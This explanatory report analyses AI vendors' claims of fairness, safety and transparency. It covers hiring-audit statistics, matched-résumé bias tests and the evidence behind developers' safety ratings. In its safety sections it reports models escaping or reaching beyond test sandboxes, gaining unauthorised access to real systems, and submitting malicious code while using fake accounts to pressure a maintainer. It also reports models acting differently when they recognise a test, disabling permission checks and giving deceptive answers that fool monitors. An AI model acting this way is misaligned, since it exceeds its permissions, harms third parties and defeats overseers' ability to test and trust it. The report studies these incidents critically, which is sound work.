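IntelliVision settled, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5-0. The order bans the company from misrepresenting how its software performs for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim a lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable tests. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

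### Ferguson's argument

The complaint did not define bias. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for it but wrote separately, because he worried that people would think the FTC had adopted a definition. Ferguson's argument has six steps:

1. People disagree, on philosophical and political grounds, about what makes software biased. Besides error rates, intent and care in training, they may consider whether a disparity reflects a real difference or a limitation that would be impossible or uneconomical to overcome.
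2. The FTC can decide the case without choosing among these definitions.
3. IntelliVision used the word "bias" without defining it, and so left buyers to decide what it meant.
4. A seller must have support for every reasonable meaning of its claim, under the FTC's rule on ambiguous advertising.
5. A reasonable buyer could take "zero gender or racial bias", in this context, to mean equal false positive and false negative rates.
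6. IntelliVision's software did not have equal rates.

He concluded that there was reason to believe the claim was false or unsubstantiated. Showing that its developers had good intentions would not have helped IntelliVision, because that would support only one of the claim's reasonable meanings.

The weakest point in the argument is its claim about what a reasonable buyer would think, since Ferguson cites no survey. But his reading is plausible for face recognition. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and most buyers would expect an unbiased scanner to get it wrong equally often for everyone. The conflict between fairness measures is also a weak defence for IntelliVision. If strangers try to get past the scanner equally often regardless of who owns the house, the base rates are equal, so equal error rates are compatible with equal precision.

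Sellers of hiring tools have a harder claim to support, because reasonable meanings of "unbiased" can conflict, as those of "fair" can. When the proportion of suitable applicants differs between groups, a hiring tool can have equal selection rates and equal error rates across those groups only if its results carry no information about who is suitable.

Ferguson was right that the definition is in dispute. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. In the hiring example, if another 800 clearly unsuitable people from group B applied and the tool rejected them all, group B's false positive rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent, even though the tool treated the original applicants exactly as before.

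### The audits New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bans employers from using an automated tool to assess job candidates unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) bases the audit on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants, 51 of 100 Asian applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants. The impact ratios are 1 for white applicants, 51/60 = 0.85 for Asian applicants and 45/60 = 0.75 for black applicants. Auditors repeat the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of race and sex.

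Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of 0.75 would therefore raise concern, but the ratio of 0.85 would not. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide to the law, explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws still ban discrimination.

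The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb and doesn't account for sample size. If a tool gives everyone a 50 percent chance of being selected and 25 people apply from each of two groups, the ratio of selection rates will fall below 0.8 about two times in five by luck alone. With many thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.85 could be strong evidence of a real difference, yet the tool would still satisfy the rule.

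When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, that includes about 6 percent of one group and 4 percent of the other, a ratio of about two-thirds.

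The audit also doesn't test whether the tool chooses good applicants. A tool that picked people at random would therefore do well in a large sample, much as a model that guessed did on the BBQ benchmark.

### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. The state comptroller has since reviewed the city's enforcement of the law.

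At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This is less serious than it sounds, because one audit can contain many ratios, some for small groups. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96 percent of the individual ratios across 13 reports were above 0.8. None of the low ratios in the larger study came from comparing men with women overall.

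About three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, while 16 percent used test data. DCWP allows test data when there is too little historical data, and it sets no standards for the test data. One audit used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Such results may have nothing to do with how the tool treats applicants.

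Auditors may also pool historical data from several employers. If one employer passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, its impact ratio is 0.6. If another passes 400 of 800 men and 400 of 800 women, the pooled pass rates are 50 percent for men and 46 percent for women. The pooled ratio is 0.92, and both employers could publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical results in audits that different companies had posted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some underlying analyses.

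### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Missing data on race or sex was the most common problem, affecting some applicants in 83 percent of the audits. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP doesn't let auditors infer race or sex, for example from names, which avoids wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

Missing data on applicants' sex can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool passed 500 of 1,000 men and 90 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9 for women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all (90 of 300 women passed) and 1.27 if it passed them all (190 of 300).

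Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the published ratios, and 70 percent of the lower limits were below 0.8. These limits assume the worst case, so 70 percent of the true ratios aren't necessarily below 0.8. The researchers say that the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share of lower limits below 0.8 fell to 28 percent. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool passed, but the law doesn't require this.

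### "Passed unanimously"

Vendors have presented these audits as proof that their products are unbiased. RippleMatch (2023), a recruiting platform, announced that it had "passed unanimously and with no exceptions". Sense, which sells recruiting software, wrote that it had completed an audit by the firm Holistic AI, "ensuring that our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". In a press release about the audit, Sense added that customers could be confident "that they are always identifying the most qualified candidates".

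Impact ratios can't support either of Sense's statements. They compare how often each group succeeds, so they don't show what influenced any decision or whether the successful candidates were qualified. Sense also told readers that, under the four-fifths rule, a hiring process "is biased" if a ratio is below 0.8. The rule treats a low ratio only as evidence of adverse impact and doesn't treat a higher one as proof of fairness.

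A later audit of one of Sense's products shows that good impact ratios may establish little. Holistic AI's *Summary of Results for Sense's Chatbot* (2024) reports ratios of 0.94 or more for every racial group large enough to count. Sense had supplied 20,203 records from 11 agencies, and the auditor removed 6,174 of them because of missing values, leaving 14,029. But the results by race add up to only 8,607 people, 43 percent of the original records, and the summary doesn't explain the difference.

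The people left out of the race results also seem to have done worse. About 94 percent of the candidates whose race was known counted as successes, compared with 90 percent of all candidates, which implies a rate of only about 84 percent for those left out. If they came disproportionately from one group, the published ratio for that group is too high.

A "success" in this audit meant that the chatbot had labelled the conversation positive or neutral, not that the candidate had moved forward. Sense says that its customers set the rules that determine the chatbot's screening decisions, so the audit may not have measured those decisions at all.

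The four-fifths rule is also easy to satisfy when nearly everyone succeeds. The chatbot labelled about 10 percent of Asian candidates' conversations negative, roughly three times the 3 percent for Hispanic candidates, but the impact ratio was 0.94, which passes the rule.

These gaps aren't evidence that the chatbot is biased, and the auditor disclosed the figures that reveal most of them. Sense could have made an accurate claim from the same audit: "Among candidates of known race, the chatbot rated conversations positive or neutral at similar rates for each large group, from 90 to 97 percent."

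Some audit reports are more careful. In one published by Harver (2025), another vendor, the auditor explains that it built its criteria specifically for Local Law 144 and sought reasonable assurance that the company's statements, including its test results, were free of material misstatement. This is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether Harver's figures are right, but it isn't a finding that the product is unbiased.

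### Tests with matched résumés

Researchers can test for unequal treatment directly by sending a model two identical résumés under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models this way, each with 24,024 pairs of résumés and about 6,000 real US job postings. One name in each pair was distinctively black and the other distinctively white, and the model had to decide whether to offer a phone interview.

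GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four had no statistically significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or by sex.

Human employers do worse than most of these models on the same kind of test. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names. Eleven of the 13 newer models had smaller gaps in either direction. The comparison is rough because the size of the gap depends on how often the employer or model gives a positive response. But it supports a claim that some current models discriminate less by name than large employers did.

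A name can change a model's answer even when the average gap is zero. Each of the newer models gave different answers to the two résumés in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent of the total. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the share was 15 percent, although its average gap was only 3 points. Many of these differences cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help a candidate who loses an interview because of a name. Some of the differences may reflect sensitivity to particular names rather than to race.

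Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train their models explain the shift, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023. They also tested general-purpose models with a single prompt, not the products that vendors build on them. Other tasks can give different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which software that matches résumés to jobs favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons.

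Matched tests and impact ratios measure different things, so neither can replace the other. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, treats a changed decision within a matched pair as evidence about how the agent decides, while an audit under the New York law measures outcomes for real applicants. A model that ignores names could still reject more women because it penalises career breaks. *AgentFairBench* also measures whether an agent demands extra evidence about candidates from some groups, which current New York audits don't examine.

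### Recruiters with and without AI

Most vendors sell their tools as aids to recruiters, so the fairness of the final list depends on both the tool and the recruiter. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters, AI and a combination of the two at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 candidate searches made between April 2023 and July 2025, and measured whether men and women with suitable qualifications had equal chances of selection.

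Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves. These results support using the tool as an aid, but not letting it choose candidates by itself.

The recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on how hard the job seemed to fill. The fairest lists may therefore have come from jobs that were easier to fill fairly. Kaya works for Jobindex. The researchers also had to infer the gender of more than a third of the people in the database, which DCWP would not allow in a New York audit.

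Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so human review may work less well elsewhere. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI that favored some races. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. A vendor that cites human review as a safeguard against bias should be able to show how often its customers' recruiters reject the tool's recommendations, and whether the final lists are fairer when they do.

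## Claims that a model is safe

A bias audit counts decisions that a tool has already made, but a claim that an AI model is safe is mostly about future harm, which is often too rare or too serious to wait for and count. Developers therefore test for warning signs, such as whether a model answers dangerous questions, and infer the risk from the results.

### A score, a judgment and a promise

A developer that calls a model safe may be reporting a score on a safety test, such as "Our model refuses 94 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench" (a public set of harmful requests). It may instead be judging that a risk is below some threshold, as in "The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure". Or it may be promising that the model will behave well for customers, as in OpenAI's alleged assurance to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

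A score depends on the prompts and how the testers graded the answers. A judgment also needs an argument connecting the scores to real harm, and a view about how much harm is acceptable. A promise needs all of this, plus evidence that customers' use resembles the tests. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will always behave as intended (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

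*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims about the most capable models into five types. The examples and gaps in the table come from that paper.

| Type | Example | What developers typically leave out | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | Refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, instructions to graders | Score |
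| Alignment reduction | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Most of the training and testing setup | Score |
| Controllability | Refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The variants, the grading rules | Score |
| Red-team summary | Outside experts found no weapons-related help above the threshold | Test protocol, reasons for the threshold | Judgment |
| Risk-card summary | Low risk to critical infrastructure | Clear methods, independent access | Judgment |

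A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules.

### Are the weightiest claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They rate reproducibility as high for ordinary image-recognition results, where researchers publish their code and data, and as "near zero" for a developer's conclusions about large-scale risk.

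This ranking is their judgment, based partly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. They didn't try to reproduce a sample of claims. Their HarmBench example doesn't fit the gap they describe well, because anyone can download the HarmBench prompts. An outsider checking the 94 percent figure would more likely lack the exact model version or the grading instructions.

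Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a judgment that a risk is low can't be rerun like a test. Anyone with the model, prompts and grading rules can check whether a test score comes out at 94 percent again, but two experts with identical test results can disagree about what they imply. An outsider can still examine such a judgment if the developer publishes its evidence, threshold and reasoning.

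The thesis does fit the main case in the paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure by any developer so far, so other companies' claims are presumably harder to check.

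### When publishing a test would cause harm

Developers reply that publishing some tests would be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the details that such a person needs. Secrecy also helps keep test questions out of training data.

The reply justifies keeping some tests from the public, but not from everyone. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) release the test data for *BELLS-O*, their comparison of safety filters, only to people who apply for access, because the data includes harmful answers.

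Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish a test unless doing so created a real risk, in which case a confidential panel would examine it. If the panel couldn't see the test either, the authors could describe the result but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. This seems fair, because it limits what developers can claim without forcing them to reveal their secrets.

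Few people are qualified to sit on the proposed panel, and some of them have ties to the companies. In its pilot year, the panel would review at most five papers per conference. It wouldn't review the documents that matter most to buyers, which developers publish on their own websites.

### Mythos 5.2, from system card to headline

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presented one model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for approved organisations. Anthropic also published a system card, a developer's report on a model's testing and risks at release. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high.

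This rating is a judgment built from many smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument for earlier models as eight claims, and the company updates the argument for new models. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

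Laying out the argument this way lets a critic challenge a particular step, but the probability words are imprecise. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the risk from this source is 0.01 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.4 percent. If they mean 5 and 55 percent, which is also reasonable, the risk is 0.05 × (1 − 0.55), or about 2.3 percent. A reader could call either figure low, although the second is more than five times the first.

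In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) describes such ratings as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether it feels like enough to cross a threshold. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, and thinks the method usually produces good decisions. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested the model before release, but its agreement with Anthropic covered the model's ability to do AI research, so its findings aren't an independent check on the misalignment rating.

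The result that got the most attention came from a test of sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

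The figure measures how often the model commits a violation when it easily could. It doesn't measure whether the model could break out of a strong sandbox, or how often it misbehaves in ordinary work, where most tasks offer no such opportunity. If the same rate held in deployment, an operator who gave the model 1,000 tasks with the same weakness would see about 31 violations.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance, even if the test had only a few dozen scenarios. The difference from Opus 5.5 is much smaller. By the formula used earlier for compressed models, a tester would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to reliably detect a true difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent. A buyer moving from Mythos 5 can therefore expect much better behaviour on this kind of task, but one moving from Opus 5.5 has no reason to expect any change.

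Pogorelec's headline includes the phrase "less sandbox-breaking behavior". Kovacs's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is similar, and the article's summary adds "in controlled tests". Both headlines are true of the comparison with Mythos 5, but someone who read only the headlines wouldn't learn that the sandbox was deliberately weak or that an earlier model had done about as well.

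A more serious limitation is that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A driver who notices an examiner in the car may drive more carefully than usual, so the examiner learns less about how the person drives alone.

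AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

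A simple calculation shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 also considered the possibility of a test in 96 percent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. If it behaved the same way regardless, its rate of violations would be 3.1 percent with or without awareness. But if all the violations came from the other 4 percent of scenarios, the rate there would be

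0.031 ÷ 0.04 = 78 percent

The overall result is the same in both cases, so the test alone can't distinguish them. Like the lower limits Gerchick and colleagues calculated for missing applicants, the 78 percent is a worst case, not an estimate.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines an Anthropic measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools that read the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. Mythos 5.2 got a high score on 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

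If awareness affected 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, and every violation came from the other 57 percent, the violation rate in those unaffected scenarios would be 5.4 percent. That rate is much more reassuring than 78 percent, but it is representative only if the unaffected scenarios are otherwise typical. They may not be, because the most tempting scenarios may also look the most like tests. As cheema complains, Anthropic reports how common awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

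In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

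In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Believing it was in a test may therefore have made its behaviour worse. But this doesn't fully excuse the behaviour, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

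Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because good scores are consistent with both explanations. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test, for example by comparing an artificial scenario with a replay of a real customer's work. If the violation rate stayed at about 3 percent in both, Anthropic's figure would be much stronger evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

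### Safety ratings and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's risk ratings changed during the year, for reasons given in its own disclosures. In April it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and considered that standard of rigour too low for more capable future models.

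The system card for Mythos 5 originally gave its alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". The discrepancy was a drafting error, but a reader couldn't have worked out the correct rating from the test scores. Anthropic repeated the "very low" rating on 24 July in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

Six days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. It found a fourth case in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that case to January, before Anthropic issued any of the "very low" ratings above. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic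 harm at "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating.

These incidents show that Anthropic rated catastrophic risk "very low" without knowing some of the relevant facts. They don't prove the rating was wrong, because no catastrophe occurred. The company deserves credit for looking for those facts and raising its risk rating when it found them. California law bars frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so they have a legal as well as a scientific reason to correct a rating.

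OpenAI's record has a similar gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that its system cards describe the severe risks it tracks and the outside evaluators it uses. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The disclosure contradicts the claim that the environment was isolated. It also weakens any safety judgment that relied on containment, but it doesn't by itself show that the models were too unsafe to release.

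The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models got past a barrier. In Anthropic's four cases there was no barrier, because a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, although the operators had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. AISI had deliberately left the connection on, which was its standard practice at the time. An accurate statement about how a model behaves inside a working sandbox would not have helped in the Anthropic or AISI cases.

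Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches harder will find more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and later widened the search to 481 million. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence, but a search that finds four out of four known incidents could still miss up to about half of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence.

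### Why attack success rates rarely compare

An attack success rate measures how often attempts to make a model break its safety rules succeed. Sellers like to compare these rates, since a model at 2 percent sounds safer than a rival at 18 percent. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such comparisons are invalid. It found that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences" (quoted in Vishwarupe and colleagues).

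The reported success rate of attacks on a model depends partly on what evaluators count as a success. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent. If evaluators count single attempts, the rate will be 2 percent. If they make ten attempts with each harmful request and count the request as a success when any of them works, the rate for the same model will be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With 100 attempts per request, it will be about 87 percent.

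The grader matters as well. Testers often use another AI model to decide whether an answer was harmful, and it makes mistakes:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If 2 percent of a model's answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless answers will report a rate of 4.7 percent. A grader that catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent will report 1.9 percent. When harmful answers are this rare, most of the answers the first grader flags are harmless. Some models also make grading harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive answers from leading models fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested.

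Reports may also use different requests, or one may test a model with its safeguards on and another with them off. To compare two models fairly, a tester has to use the same requests, number of attempts and grader for both, and check by hand that the grader is equally accurate on each model's answers.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A model's safety score can improve even if its developer did nothing specifically to make it safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on general ability tests, then measured how closely those scores correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of the benchmarks, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

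The Brier score, which researchers use to test whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, can improve simply because a model gets more answers right. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence scores 0.09. Both models' stated confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the more accurate model gets a much better score.

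Researchers have since built tests that separate the two properties. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, compares a model's assertions under pressure with its answers without pressure, so extra knowledge doesn't automatically raise the score. Safety scores evidently don't always rise with ability. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure on MASK than its recent predecessors, though it was more capable than most of them. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

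Evaluation awareness has since created another way for safety scores to rise with capability. A more capable model may be better at spotting tests, and if it behaves better when it spots one, its score will rise even on a benchmark that doesn't test knowledge. A seller who wants to claim progress on safety should compare the new model with one of similar ability that lacks the new safety training, and vary how obvious the test is.

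### Commercial safety filters

Many companies add a filter that screens users' requests or a model's answers for harmful content. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 such systems from 17 developers in June 2026. Some were specialised filters, and others were general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. None of the researchers sells filters, but the publisher of one earlier ranking does, and its own products came top in most categories.

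The best specialised filters and the best general-purpose models detected 93 to 96 percent of ordinary harmful content, with similarly low false positive rates. The filters were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. They were also slower, and the leading closed models cost ten to a hundred times as much.

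A detection rate means little to a buyer without the false positive rate, because most messages are harmless. Suppose a service handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and is considering two filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 900 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
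| Share of blocks that are correct | 9% | 47% |

A seller could advertise A as the better filter because it catches 50 more harmful messages, but it also blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. A service for children might accept that trade-off, but a pharmacy whose customers have good reasons to ask about overdoses might not.

*BELLS-O* can't distinguish filters as finely as this example requires. Its set of ordinary requests has 1,100 harmful messages but only 300 harmless ones. By the rule of three, a filter that flagged none of the 300 could still have a false positive rate of nearly 1 percent. The researchers ran the test five times, which shows how much a filter's answers vary but doesn't add new messages. They also left out borderline content, so real customers will probably see more false positives and more missed harmful messages.

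Vendors sometimes advertise a different measure, a drop in blocked requests. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, the new one would block 450. Those 450 could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 45. Blocking all 100 would be a large improvement for users without reducing safety, but blocking only 45 would seriously reduce safety by letting through 55 dangerous requests that the old version stopped, so the claim of equal robustness needs a separate test.

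No developer has grounds to say that its safeguards can't be bypassed. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, states that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A developer could fairly cite a result like that for its own model, as long as it stated how skilled the testers were and how much time they had.

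### What a well-supported safety claim would state

Vishwarupe and colleagues would require each claim to come with a scope statement that names the version tested, the test environment, the safeguards and graders in place, and the remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty from evaluation awareness. A claim about the sandbox test, with invented numbers, might read: "We ran the release version of the model, without its cybersecurity safeguards, in 2,000 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. It used outside files or credentials in 62 of them (3.1 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 4.0). When we removed the signs that the scenarios were tests, the rate was 3.6 percent. We have not measured the rate in customers' work."

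A developer that judges a risk to be low would also have to define "low", preferably as a range of probabilities over a stated period, and say what evidence would change its judgment. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" would have been easier to assess if the company had said in April what kind of incident would raise or lower its rating. Outside reviewers should state which parts of the argument they examined and what the developer let them see.

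A claim about how a model behaves in use needs data from that use, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes some. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with the model and caught it working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long task may take hundreds. At 200 completions per task, a rate just under 0.01 percent could mean an incident in almost 2 percent of tasks. The figure also excludes any incidents the monitoring missed. A developer could estimate the share missed by planting known violations among the transcripts, and publish the share that its monitors caught.

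## Claims of openness and transparency

AI companies use the word "transparent" in several senses, and a product can be transparent in one sense without being transparent in the others. For example, a developer that publishes its safety tests can fairly call itself transparent about those tests.

| What the seller offers | What the buyer gets | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Documents on how the developer built and tested the model | Look for the particular fact you need, and ask who has verified it |
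| Open weights or code | Files that others can run and change | List what is missing for rebuilding the model |
| An explanation of an output | Reasons for one decision | Change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes |
| Visible reasoning | Text the model writes before it answers | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A company can release the weights while saying nothing about the training data, or publish hundreds of pages about a model whose weights no outsider can download.

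### How the transparency index scores developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much large developers disclose about their main models. The latest edition covers 13 companies (Wan, Klyman et al., *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

The index has 100 indicators, and a company's score is out of 100. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data, energy and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested them; and 36 cover its use after release. The researchers gather what each company has published, score it, and let the company respond. Seven companies wrote their own reports for this edition. The researchers compiled the other six, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

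The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and such overlap can inflate test results.

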